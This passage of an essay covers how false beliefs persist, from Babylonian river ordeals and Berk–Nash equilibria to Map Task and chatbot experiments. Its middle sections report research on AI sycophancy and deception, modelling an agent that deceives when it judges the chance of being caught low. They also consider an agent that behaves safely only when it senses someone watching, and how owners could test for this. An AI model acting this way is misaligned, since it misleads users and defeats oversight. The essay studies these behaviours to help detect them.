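People can also experiment, and a patient person has a reason to, because whatever they learn will be useful for years. Fudenberg and Levine (2003), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, ask which false beliefs would survive among patient, rational people. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws nearly four thousand years old. Under its second law, a man accused of a crime could jump into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the accuser was put to death and the accused took the accuser's house.

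The Babylonian law seems to rest on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine wonder why the Babylonians used accusers and a river. People who believe this about drowning might also believe that lightning strikes criminals, and that belief would deter crime without trials.

Their lightning game has one player, who can commit a crime or stay out of trouble. Lightning strikes with the same small probability either way. If people believe that lightning always strikes criminals, and being struck is bad enough, they stay out of trouble. This is a self-confirming equilibrium because nobody commits a crime, so nobody sees a criminal go unharmed.

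The river game has two players, a suspect and an accuser. If the suspect commits no crime, both players get 0. If he commits one, it is worth *B*₁ to him, and the accuser, who knows who did it, can name the criminal or falsely name somebody else. A false accusation is worth *B*₂ to her. Whoever she names goes into the river and drowns with probability *p*, guilty or not. A punished player loses *P*, whether that player is the suspect or an accuser whose victim survives. Fudenberg and Levine assume that *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both smaller than *pP*.

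Suppose, for example, that *p* = ½, *P* = 10 and *B*₁ = *B*₂ = 2. If accusers tell the truth, a crime brings the suspect 2 − ½ × 10 = −3 on average, so he is better off not committing one. An accuser who tells the truth gets −5 on average, because half the time the criminal survives and she is punished. If she believes that innocent people never drown, she expects a lie to bring 2 − 10 = −8, so she tells the truth, which deters crime. In fact, innocent people drown as often as guilty ones, so a lie would bring her 2 − 5 = −3, and only her false belief keeps her from lying.

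Suppose young people grow up with these beliefs but have some doubts. In the lightning game, they test the belief by committing a few crimes. Nothing happens to them, so they continue, and people stop holding the belief. In the river game, young suspects also try a few crimes. Accusers name them, many of them drown, and the rest learn that crime is not worth the risk. (Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each player as a family or a gang, so that the player still learns when a member drowns.) Crime becomes rare, so people are rarely called on to accuse anyone. An accuser who tried lying might learn that it benefits her, but she would probably wait a very long time for a chance to lie again.

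The same invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people care about each year 5 percent less than the year before, and a single trial settles whether a belief is true. For someone who could commit a crime every year, all the later opportunities together are worth 19 times as much as today's. If she thought only about today, she would need to be 80 percent sure that the lightning belief was false before trying a crime, but if she also counted the later crimes, she would need to be only about 17 percent sure. An accuser who thought only about today would need to be 60 percent sure that the river belief was false before lying. If she has a one in a thousand chance of being an accuser in any later year, counting the future lowers this only to about 59.5 percent, so she has almost no reason to lie just to test the belief.

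Whether a false belief survives therefore depends partly on how many departures from normal play it takes to expose it. In both games, people normally stay out of trouble. A single crime is enough to expose the truth about lightning, but the truth about the river comes out only if somebody commits a crime and somebody else then lies about it. Fudenberg and Levine prove, for a class of games that includes the river game, that a false belief can survive even among very patient people if exposing it takes two departures, but not if it takes only one and correcting the belief would change what people do.

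The river is also necessary. In a version without it, truthful accusations always lead to punishment and accusers risk nothing. An accuser then knows she gains from lying, so she lies, and crime becomes worthwhile.

### When such beliefs break down

The belief in the river can last only if accusers cannot choose how often they accuse. Fudenberg and Levine exclude cases like the doctor who murders his wife and blames a one-armed man, because someone who can create the occasion for a lie can also practise lying. Repeated accusers are less of a problem, since people stop believing them. If crimes happened at a fixed rate whatever people believed, sufficiently patient accusers would eventually test the river with a false accusation. The belief also could not last if people kept taking every possible action by mistake from time to time.

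The model also assumes that people learn only from their own cases. The Babylonians used the river because they had no other way of knowing who was guilty. Only the people who had lied could compare a trial's result with the truth, so even a public record of who drowned would not have helped to correct the belief.

Fudenberg and Levine say their game is only loosely based on the real code, and nobody knows how often Babylonians lied about crimes. The general point about frequency fits some of the historical cases better. Killings were common around the Great Lakes, and within a few decades the French and Algonquians learned what to expect from each other after one. The two meanings of the Treaty of Wuchale diverged one step away from ordinary business, and Menelik exposed them by writing letters.

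### The least wrong belief

The accuser would change her mind if she saw enough innocent people drown. Other people see all the evidence they need and still don't change their minds, because the truth is not among the possibilities they consider. Economists say such people have a misspecified model. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes what they end up believing and doing. The name comes partly from a 1966 result in statistics by Berk, about what people come to believe when they learn by the rules of probability but have excluded the truth from the start.

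Let *θ* stand for one of the explanations a player considers. Each *θ* predicts how likely the player is to observe each outcome *y* after an action *a*. The gap between the true probabilities *Q*(*y*) and the predicted ones *Q*_θ(*y*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*Q* ‖ *Q*_θ) = Σ *Q*(*y*) log [*Q*(*y*) / *Q*_θ(*y*)]

The gap between an explanation's predictions and what actually happens is zero when the predictions are exactly right, and large when frequent outcomes are unlikely under the explanation. An explanation's score is the average of its gaps across actions, weighted by how often the player takes each action. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, every action the player takes is best given their beliefs, and they believe only explanations with the lowest score. This score only has to be as low as the player's model allows, whereas a self-confirming equilibrium requires a gap of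 zero for every action the player takes.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about the effects of praise in flight training. In the formal version, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent random draws from the same bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the instructor's comments have no effect. A student who did badly the first time will probably do better the second, and one who did well will probably do worse. The instructor does not consider this, and thinks the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of praise or criticism, plus some luck.

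Suppose the teacher starts by praising every performance above 0 and criticising every one below it. The students he praises average about 0.8 the first time and 0 the second, so the best-fitting explanation is that praise lowers performance by 0.8. By the same reasoning, criticism seems to raise it by 0.8. He therefore starts criticising some students who did fairly well. He dislikes this because it is dishonest and could hurt his reputation, so the model includes a penalty that grows with the size of the lie.

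If the penalty for lying is twice the size of the lie (an illustrative choice), he stops once he is criticising everyone who scores below about 0.88, roughly four students in five. He then believes that criticism adds about 0.33 and that praise takes away about 1.43. These beliefs justify his behaviour, which produces the averages they are based on. If his criticism has no effect and lying carries any penalty, he would do better to be honest with everyone.

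The instructor's records contain plenty of evidence against his view, since a graph of second performances against first ones would show no relation between them. But he uses the records only to estimate how much praise and criticism change performance, and never asks whether they change it at all. Data from thousands more students would make him more confident in the same wrong estimates. British officials in Tivland may have been in a similar position when they commissioned studies to find the right native authority, since the studies could change their minds about who held it but not about whether anyone did.

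The behaviour of such learners may never settle down, but Esponda and Pouzo prove that if it does, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the explanations players consider include the true one, this is a Nash equilibrium when the evidence fits only one explanation and a self-confirming equilibrium when it fits several.

### Players who suspect that they are wrong

The instructor trusts his model completely. Formenti studies players who treat their beliefs as approximations and worry that the truth lies outside them. A player who thinks that *q* is the best available description of the others values an action *a* at

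*V*(*a*) = min over *p* of [*U*(*a*, *p*) + *c*(*p*, *q*)]

For each alternative description *p*, the player takes the payoff that action *a* would bring if *p* were true and adds a penalty *c* that grows as *p* moves away from *q*. The value of the action is the lowest of these totals. A small penalty gives far-fetched dangers a lot of weight, so it represents a very cautious player.

This caution can end a cooperation that works. In one of Formenti's examples, with labels added here for clarity, a player can choose a joint venture that pays 1 if her partner cooperates and 0 if he does not, or a safe option that always pays ½. Her partner always cooperates, and she knows this because she has full information about what he has done. Let *p* be the chance that he cooperates, so that her best description is *p* = 1, and let the penalty be *λ*(1 − *p*)². With *λ* = 1, she values the venture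 at ¾ and stays in it. With the same information but any *λ* below ½, she values it at *λ*, which is less than the safe option pays, so she leaves.

Better feedback has a more predictable effect. Formenti proves that any pattern of play that can last when players get detailed feedback can also last when they get less. Only the true belief survives complete feedback, while any belief survives if there is no feedback at all. More caution changes how people act on what they know, but they need feedback to learn more.

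These results describe equilibria, but Formenti does not model how players reach them. We therefore can't use the thesis to predict how long a false belief would take to disappear once feedback improved.

### Flattery as a sensible response to a wrong model

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash ideas to sycophancy, where AI systems flatter their users, including by agreeing with false statements. In the simplest version of their model, a user states something false and an AI agent either agrees or corrects it. The user approves of agreement with probability *p*_S and of correction with probability *p*_H.

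The agent in the equations aims for approval, but its model of users is wrong. It treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale. If agreeing wins approval with probability *θ*, it assumes that correcting wins approval with probability 1 − *θ*. It therefore has no way to represent a user who likes both. If *π* is the share of answers in which the agent agrees, the best-fitting value is

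*θ*\* = *π* *p*_S + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*_H)

The agent agrees when *θ*\* is above ½ and corrects when it is below. "Belief" here means only this number, so the argument does not depend on whether language models have beliefs.

Suppose that users approve of 60 percent of agreeing answers and 90 percent of corrections. An agent with an accurate model would always correct users. An agent with the wrong model that has always agreed finds *θ*\* = 0.6, concludes that corrections would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and goes on agreeing. This is an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium, because the agent has never tried a correction. If it now corrects one user in ten, *θ*\* = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, which still favours agreement, even though users approve of its corrections much more often. It would have to correct more than a fifth of the time before the evidence changed its behaviour,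 whereas a few experiments would be enough for Fudenberg and Levine's young criminals.

Xu and colleagues work out every combination, and four cases cover nearly all of them:

| How often users approve | Agent with the wrong model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over half the time, correction under half | Always flatters | Flatters |
| Correction over half the time, agreement under half | Always corrects | Corrects |
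| Both over half the time | Either habit can last | Does whichever wins more approval |
| Both under half the time | Switches back and forth | Does whichever wins more approval |

Honesty is the only lasting outcome if it gets approval more than half the time and flattery gets it less than half the time. It is not enough for honesty to get more approval than flattery. The threshold is one half because of the mistaken assumption that the two approval probabilities add up to one, and a different mistake about users would give a different threshold.

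This can become a working misunderstanding between a user and an AI system. A user who takes the system's agreement as confirmation that they were right will approve of it, and their approval makes further agreement more likely. Meanwhile, the conversations go smoothly and the scores are good.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and gave it users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. In each of 50 rounds, the model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them, and it could see its last ten choices and scores. They tested 100 combinations of approval rates for the two answers. The models almost never flattered users where the theory predicts only honesty. They switched answers most often when both usually failed,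 and results varied widely between runs when both usually succeeded.

These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation in which the agent has no mistaken theory about users. An agent that judges the two answers separately, guesses that an untried answer would succeed half the time, and never experiments would also get stuck on flattery when both answers usually succeed. When both usually fail, it would keep switching, because it would forget its old failures after ten rounds. One could test between the two explanations by showing a model a history of many flattering answers with fair scores and a few honest ones with better scores. An agent with the wrong theory could still flatter, but one that judged the answers separately would correct the user.

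A second model in *Epistemic Traps* concerns deception. The agent's reward is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught, so deception has the higher expected reward only if the chance of getting caught is below 45 percent. The agent can consider only a limited range of values for that chance. If the whole range is below 45 percent, the agent goes on deceiving however often it gets caught. If the whole range is above 45 percent, it never deceives. If the range includes values on both sides, the agent can stay honest because it believes the risk is high, and it then never tests that belief.

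In the matching experiment, models set up to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when they were certain to be caught, while models set up to be pessimistic almost never did, even when there was no risk. But the researchers set these beliefs in the prompt, so the experiment mostly shows that the models acted on the beliefs about risk they were given. It provides little evidence about whether training leaves models with fixed beliefs of this kind. Neither experiment changed the models' weights, as training does, and real conversations allow far more than two possible answers. The paper therefore provides better evidence that flattery could persist in this way than that it does.

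### What a track record can show

The person who relies on an AI system has a similar problem. The agent in the first section asks for confirmation before every deletion, either because it avoids irreversible steps or because it reacts to the word "delete". Suppose these two explanations predict different behaviour in one use in 1,000, when the agent has to overwrite a database and the word does not appear.

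In routine cases, both readings predict the same behaviour with equal probability, so each routine success multiplies the odds between them by 1, and even 10,000 successes leave the odds unchanged. The successes do show that the agent handles routine work well, which may be what the owner mostly cares about.

A long record can still be evidence, because it probably includes some cases where the two readings diverge. The chance of meeting none in *n* uses is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 61 percent after 500 uses and 5 percent after 3,000. After 3,000 uses without an unconfirmed overwrite, the odds in favour of the safer reading would have risen about twentyfold.

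This assumes that the owner would have noticed every such departure. If people notice only a fifth of them, perhaps because nobody misses the old data for months, the chance of noticing none in 3,000 uses is about 55 percent.

| Uses with no problem noticed | Increase in the odds if people notice every departure | Increase if they notice a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 3,000 | 20 times | 1.8 times |

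Suppose the worse reading is true, each routine use brings a gain of 1, and each unconfirmed overwrite brings a loss of 200. The owner then gains an average of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 200 ≈ 0.80 per use. On average, the owner benefits from relying on the agent despite being wrong about why it behaves as it does.

Then the owner moves the agent to database work, and diverging cases rise to one in 20. The average becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 200 = −9.05, a loss of about 9 per use. Neither the agent nor its record has changed. If people still notice only a fifth of the departures, the owner will on average notice the first one after 100 uses. By then there will have been about five departures and a net loss of roughly 900, more than a third of what the owner gained from 3,000 uses of the old kind.

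### What deliberate tests add

The owner can create diverging cases instead of waiting for them. For example, the owner could copy the database and give the agent tasks that involve overwriting the copy but do not contain the word "delete". Suppose an agent that avoids irreversible steps would ask for confirmation in 95 percent of these tasks, and one that reacts to the word would ask in 10 percent, for unrelated reasons. Each time the agent asks, the odds in favour of the safer reading rise by a factor of 9.5. Three requests in a row raise the odds by a factor of more than 850, compared with at most 20 for 3,000 ordinary uses.

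More tests also help show how reliable the agent is. An agent that failed to ask in a tenth of diverging cases would have only about a 4 percent chance of getting through 30 tests without a failure. In ordinary use, the owner would see 30 diverging cases only after about 30,000 uses, and would probably overlook many of them because, unlike in a test, the owner wouldn't know where to look.

An owner can still have little reason to run the tests, like the accuser by the river. When the two readings diverge in only one case in 1,000, relying on the agent is worthwhile under both, so the test results would not change the owner's decision to use it. The results become valuable if the work changes and the readings diverge more often. At one diverging case in 20, an owner who thinks the readings equally likely should expect to lose about 4 per use by relying on the agent, and would do better to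 stop. Knowing which reading is true would let the owner keep the agent when it is safe, which is worth 0.5 per use on average. If each test costs as much as one routine use brings in, that gain would cover 30 tests within about 60 uses. The best time to run them is before moving the agent to the new work, when nothing seems wrong.

Tests separate only the readings that the tester has thought of. The first section mentioned a third possibility, that the agent asks when it sees signs that a person is reading along. If the owner watches all 30 tests, such an agent will pass every one, and the owner will settle on the better of two wrong explanations, as the instructor did. Repeating some tests at night, with no sign of anyone there, would separate this reading from the safer one. It would also help to check how well the favoured reading predicts the results on its own. If it predicts that the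 agent will ask in 95 percent of tests and the agent asks in 60 percent, it may still fit the results much better than the other reading, but the owner should look for a third explanation.

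## Laboratory experiments on unnoticed misunderstanding between people

Experimenters can set up diverging cases for people, much as an owner can for an AI agent by giving it a copied database. Experimenters also know what information each side had, which historians of Hawaii or the Great Lakes had to infer. In the Map Task, which Anne Anderson and colleagues published in 1991, two people have slightly different maps of the same place, and neither can see the other's. One person, the giver, describes aloud a route marked on their map, and the other, the follower, tries to draw the same route.

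The maps have the same starting point and many of the same landmarks, but the researchers made them differ on purpose. Some landmarks appear on only one map. Others have a different name on each map, so the giver's "old mill" is the follower's "mill wheel". One landmark appears twice on each giver's map, but the follower's map shows only the copy farther from the route, so a follower who heads for it is likely to go wrong.

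### One parked van or two

*Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) gives a simplified example in which the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver means the upper van and tells the follower to go to "the parked van". The follower agrees and picks the only van on their map. Until the giver has to say "No!", both have good reason to think they understand each other, because the follower knew the name, found a van and said yes.

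In one of the real conversations, the landmark was a "vast meadow". The giver mentioned a meadow, meaning the lower of two, and when the follower asked, confirmed that it was the vast meadow. The follower then placed it just below the blacksmith's and the carpenter's, where the upper meadow was, and the giver went along with this. After they had moved on to other landmarks, the giver mentioned the lower meadow again and the follower could not find it.

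The original labels for these conversations identified landmarks by name, so the two meadows counted as one. Li and colleagues separately recorded what each person meant by 13,081 references to landmarks, across 128 conversations and 16 pairs of maps. They call a reference misunderstood if the two people link it to different landmarks.

| How the landmark appears | References | Share misunderstood |
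|---|---|---|
| The same on both maps | 8,333 | 0.2% |
| Under different names | 914 | 1.4% |
| On one map only | 2,878 | 3.2% |
| Twice on the giver's map, once on the follower's | 956 | 12.0% |
| All landmarks | 13,081 | 1.8% |

The speakers misunderstood only 239 references, but nearly half of these concerned the doubled landmarks. Li and colleagues count pairs of names like "old mill" and "mill wheel" as agreement, because both names mark the same spot and the speakers usually sort them out quickly. If such pairs counted as different landmarks, the rate of misunderstanding would be 7.1 percent. Counting them as agreement seems right if the test is whether a difference would change what anyone does, since the follower draws the line in the same place either way.

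Part of the contrast follows from the design. If each map has only one landmark with a given name, a listener can confuse it only with a landmark that has a different name, as some people confused "white mountain" with "slate mountain". When a landmark is doubled, both people can use the right name, find a landmark that fits it and still be wrong about which one the other means.

An AI model, GPT-5, did most of the labelling. One of the researchers checked its labels for three conversations containing 504 references and found at least one error in 28 of the references, an accuracy of 94.4 percent. But at the average rate, 504 references would include only about nine misunderstandings, about a third of the number with errors, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model detects misunderstandings.

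GPT-5 also had both maps, and Li and colleagues think this made it overestimate how much each speaker knew. In one conversation, GPT-5 missed that the giver had mistaken the finish for the start. The two speakers misunderstood each other for nearly half the conversation, partly because the giver used angles and distances, such as "thirty degrees up the way", instead of landmarks. The true rate of misunderstanding may therefore be higher than 1.8 percent. The more than fifty-fold difference between doubled and identical landmarks is harder to dismiss, although the researchers had told the model how the maps could differ, and it may have checked those places more closely.

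Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026), in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, used the same labels to follow each landmark through a whole conversation. Pairs discussed a doubled landmark in 108 cases. They misunderstood each other at least once in 37 percent of these cases, and in 39 percent they reached agreement and later lost it, as with the vast meadow. In the whole collection, Zhu and colleagues found only 15 references where someone switched to a different landmark without a question or a check nearby.

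These participants were good at correcting misunderstandings, but the corrections did not always last. The giver and follower could settle which meadow the giver meant without the follower learning that there were two, so the same name could mislead them again. Similarly, the French and the Algonquians settled a killing without either side adopting the other's view of murder.

### Conversations with the wrong person

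A follower who goes to the wrong van may soon run into trouble, but ordinary conversation gives fewer signs of a misunderstanding. In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) asked 20 students and professors what would happen if one person in a conversation suddenly began talking as though to somebody else. All 20 expected the other person to notice.

Galantucci and Roberts had pairs of strangers chat by instant message from separate rooms for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. While each pair chatted, another pair discussed a cartoon of five different people. Four times, for 30 seconds each, the software swapped partners between the two pairs without telling anyone, and the messages still appeared under the label "Partner". Afterwards, the researchers explained that some participants had received messages meant for somebody else, and offered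 $3 to anyone who could say correctly whether this had happened to them.

They ran this with 20 people who looked for colour differences between their copies of the cartoon and another 20 who discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with. After dropping six people whose answers contradicted each other, they found that 8 of 19 had missed the swaps in the colour task and 5 of 15 in the discussion. Leaving out conversations with no obvious sign of a swap lowers these shares to 33 and 27 percent. Four judges who knew what to look for read the transcripts and misjudged only one of the 20 crossed conversations from the colour task and four of the 20 from the discussion.

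The participants may have done worse than these figures suggest, because some people suspect a trick in any psychology experiment. Of 20 others whose partners never changed, 6 said their partners had changed. Before anyone was dropped, 26 of the 40 people in crossed conversations had answered correctly. If those who noticed nothing also guessed "crossed" 30 percent of the time, then about 20 of the 26 noticed the swap and 6 guessed. About half of the 40 would then have missed the swaps, though with so few people the true share could be much higher or lower.

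Galantucci and Roberts suggest that listeners explain away odd messages because they expect what people say to be relevant. A listener could take a message about someone who isn't in the cartoon as a joke or a change of subject. Asking about it can also be socially awkward, and these strangers lost nothing by letting it pass. People take more care when mistakes have serious consequences. Galantucci and Roberts point out that pilots and air traffic controllers follow strict protocols, and they take the need for them as a sign that exact communication does not come naturally.

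### Two private codes in one firm

People can also notice that something is wrong and blame the wrong thing. For *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer made small "firms" out of pairs of students and then merged them. The members of a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, one acted as manager and described eight of them in a set order, and the other, the employee, had to pick them out. They earned more if they were quick.

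One pair first described a picture in several sentences, mentioning two men, a seated woman with short blond hair, and computers showing graphs. After several rounds they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". The average time for a round fell from 249 seconds at the start to 48 in the twentieth round.

Weber and Camerer then carried out 11 mergers, each time giving one firm's manager a second employee from another firm. The average time rose to 130 seconds in the first round after the merger. In all 11 cases the merged firm was slower over its first five rounds than the separate firms had just been. The manager's old employee slowed down too. The average fell to 61 seconds over the last five of the ten merged rounds, still above the 52 seconds of the last rounds before the merger. Five groups of three who had worked together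 from the start learned as fast as the pairs, so group size was not the problem.

Before the merger, the students saw both firms' times and predicted the merged firm's time. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too optimistic. The average prediction was 69 seconds, but the merged firms took 86. The times the students saw were accurate, but they could not tell from them that each firm was fast in its own code.

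In one merged firm, the manager asked for the picture that her old firm called "coffee mugs". The new employee, who knew it as "cupboard in back", found the right picture and asked whether there was a cupboard at the back. There was, but the manager was annoyed by then and answered, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!" They spent nearly a minute on a picture that each could have named at once to a former partner.

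Employees who had changed firms rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. Those who had stayed agreed that the newcomer had the harder job, but on average they still rated the newcomer's competence lower than each other's. So they knew that the codes differed, but still judged the newcomer by the effects of that difference.

Weber and Camerer call agreement on names for objects a huge simplification of culture. Their firms also differed from a working misunderstanding because the two codes caused delays immediately. The students had a problem to solve in every round, which is probably why they recovered so much of their speed within ten rounds.

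### How often people ask what was meant

Researchers who study conversation call it repair when speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding, for example by asking what was meant. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 requests for repair, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

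Listeners asked for clarification in similar ways in every language studied. They could ask about a whole remark ("Huh?") or one part of it ("Who?"), or offer a guess ("She had a boy?"). They generally chose the most specific question they could, which saves the speaker effort. They asked general questions like "Huh?" about twice as often in noisy conditions.

This count includes only trouble that a listener noticed and mentioned, so people who missed the swaps in the crossed conversations would not have added to it. Many of the requests were also about a word or a name, which a short question can settle. The trader and the headman would have needed to ask whether this was a sale, and neither had any reason to think of asking. A high rate of repair therefore shows that people keep small misunderstandings under control, but not that they discover large ones. Repair seems to work less well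 online, even for small misunderstandings. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, users of that discussion site often begin repairs that are never completed.

People ask for clarification less often when they think they are talking to a machine. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, had 108 adults talk for ten minutes with the chatbot Cleverbot. Some read its replies on a screen. Others sat facing a woman who heard the replies through an earpiece and spoke them aloud. The researchers told only some people in each group that the words came from a chatbot.

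*Developing the cyranoid method*, Corti's thesis, reports that in the same experiment, people who knew the words came from a chatbot had 41 percent lower odds of querying any given remark. Reading the words on a screen instead of hearing them from a person lowered the odds by 32 percent, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 52 percent. Neither change clearly affected whether people answered the chatbot's requests for clarification, but there were only 210 such requests.

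Asking for repair less often may have been sensible, because Cleverbot gave a proper answer to only about 22 percent of requests, whereas the participants managed 84 percent. When one participant queried a muddled remark about age, Cleverbot replied, "Do you have a father?" The participant said yes and asked about siblings. But every group talked to the same program, so its poor answers alone do not explain why people who knew about the program asked less. They may have expected less from the start, and so seen less point in asking or less need to make sense of an odd reply.

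The comparison may also understate how much this belief matters, because people can guess that they are talking to a machine. In another of Corti's experiments, 14 of 21 people who read a chatbot's replies on a screen said afterwards that they thought they had been talking to a computer. Only 3 of 20 who heard a person speak the chatbot's replies said so.

Abbaschian cites the Cleverbot result to argue that people catch fewer misunderstandings as AI systems take over more of their communication. The experiment supports this for a chatbot that people expected little from. Current systems answer requests for clarification far better, which might encourage people to ask more often, but their first answers might also be so convincing that people ask less. Conversation logs from current AI products are better evidence on this than a ten-minute chat with Cleverbot.

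### What a short experiment leaves out

The pairs in these experiments shared a language, and neither partner was trying to deceive the other or had power over them. They still misunderstood each other, so a historian does not need to assume deceit or a deep clash of cultures to explain how a misunderstanding began.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about why a misunderstanding would last for decades. They were too short for anyone's career to come to depend on one. In Tivland, chiefs and court members drew salaries that depended on the British view of Tiv society, but no student in a merged firm lost anything when both sides learned what "coffee mugs" meant. The follower in the Map Task could also say "I haven't got that" without risk, whereas people under colonial rule often could not.

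More time could shorten a misunderstanding as well as prolong it. Merged firms recovered because they ran into the problem in every round, and after years together a pair might know each other's habits well enough to spot an odd message immediately. But more time helps only if the two readings sometimes diverge, and they never did in the trader's first twenty seasons.

The Map Task pairs also agreed that they were copying a route, and differed only over which van or meadow the other person meant. In most of the historical cases, the parties understood the whole arrangement differently. An experiment closer to those cases would have pairs work together for months under rules that each person had learned differently, with the difference only occasionally affecting their work. The experimenter could vary how often the difference affected the work and whether anyone profited from it.

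### AI models as listeners

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, June 2026) tested whether a listener who has both maps catches the misunderstandings that the speakers miss. The listeners were five vision-language models, AI models that take images as well as text. The researchers marked one reference in a Map Task conversation and asked whether the two speakers had the same landmark in mind. The right answer was yes for 72 percent of the references.

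The best of the five in early trials, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave these results when it had the conversation up to the end of the current stage of the route:

| What the model had | Correct when the speakers agreed | Correct when they had not settled on a landmark | Correct when they misunderstood each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Conversation and both maps | 82% | 52% | 46% |
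| Conversation and the giver's map | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Conversation and the follower's map | 87% | 42% | 26% |

The maps made the model answer yes more often. Li and colleagues conclude that the model treated landmarks as agreed on when both speakers merely could have meant them. They describe this as confusing possible common ground with actual common ground (the knowledge and assumptions that two parties share and take each other to share). Written descriptions of the maps had nearly the same effect as the images. With blank images, the model answered no about four times in five, so images as such did not cause the bias.

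With both maps, the model answered yes 73 percent of the time, almost exactly the true share, so it did not overestimate agreement on average. But it answered yes too often when there was no agreement. With only one map, it made the same error and also overestimated agreement on average, answering yes 79 percent of the time.

Maps also made Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B answer yes more often, but made Qwen3-VL-4B do so less often. Gemma-3-12B mostly answered no, whatever information it was given. All five models are small and far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The answer key came from GPT-5's labels, which may miss some misunderstandings.

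Zhu and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5, on 200 references. The models did much better with the giver's map alone than with both maps, but the questions were different. With both maps, they had to judge whether the speakers meant the same landmark. With the giver's map alone, they only had to say whether the giver's words were ambiguous, which they could do by checking for two landmarks with the same name.

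Zhu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison. A model worked out the giver's meaning from the giver's map and the follower's meaning from the follower's map, and a difference between the two counted as a warning. With this method, GPT-5 and the smaller Gemma 4 both caught all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers soon repaired. When given both maps at once, GPT-5 caught 12 and Gemma 4 caught 5. This suggests that considering each person's view separately helps, at least for the weaker model. But the score does not count false alarms, so a model that gave a warning for every reference would also have caught all 13.

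## Experiments on whether people read AI systems correctly

The Map Task researchers had both maps, so they could tell when two speakers had misunderstood each other. Researchers testing whether people read an AI system correctly also need something to check those readings against. They can ask people to predict what a model will do and then run the model. They can delete part of a model's chain of thought and see whether the rest changes as a reader would expect. For some models, they can also examine the computation itself.

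### Predicting what a model will get right

Someone who tries an AI system on a few questions has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 sets of tasks, including law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

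For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the answer to one changed nobody's estimate for the other. People revised their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a mistake on an easy question made them doubt the answers to harder ones too. These would be sensible ways to judge a person, but they can fail with a language model. Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

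Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore be worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may quickly learn that the first is good only for arithmetic, but conclude that the second can do all mathematics and rely on it for single-variable calculus.

To test this on eight real systems, they trained a small language model to imitate the participants' estimates and compared its estimates with the systems' answers. Let *y* be 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be the estimated chance that it will. Each pair of questions scores

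*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

and the total is divided by the highest possible total. A larger *α* means that mistakes cost more. With *α* = 1, a user should rely on the system if it is more likely to be right than wrong. With *α* = 99, a user should rely on it only if they are 99 percent sure.

| System | Score when a user needs to be 50% sure | Score when a user needs to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
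| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the scores in the right-hand column hardly differ, and they come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the ranking could be partly chance. At *α* = 99 the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. On average, people gave those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right, whichever system produced them. The safer conclusion is that seeing one answer told people little about where any of these systems would fail.

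All eight systems are far weaker than current ones, which would get most of these questions right, so the scores are out of date. The calculus example still applies to any system whose abilities are uneven in ways that a person's usually are not.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

People can also judge an answer by how the model explains it. Users normally don't see the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of 301 participants who saw only the model's explanations. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and chose many questions for which the models gave no answer a high probability, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time.

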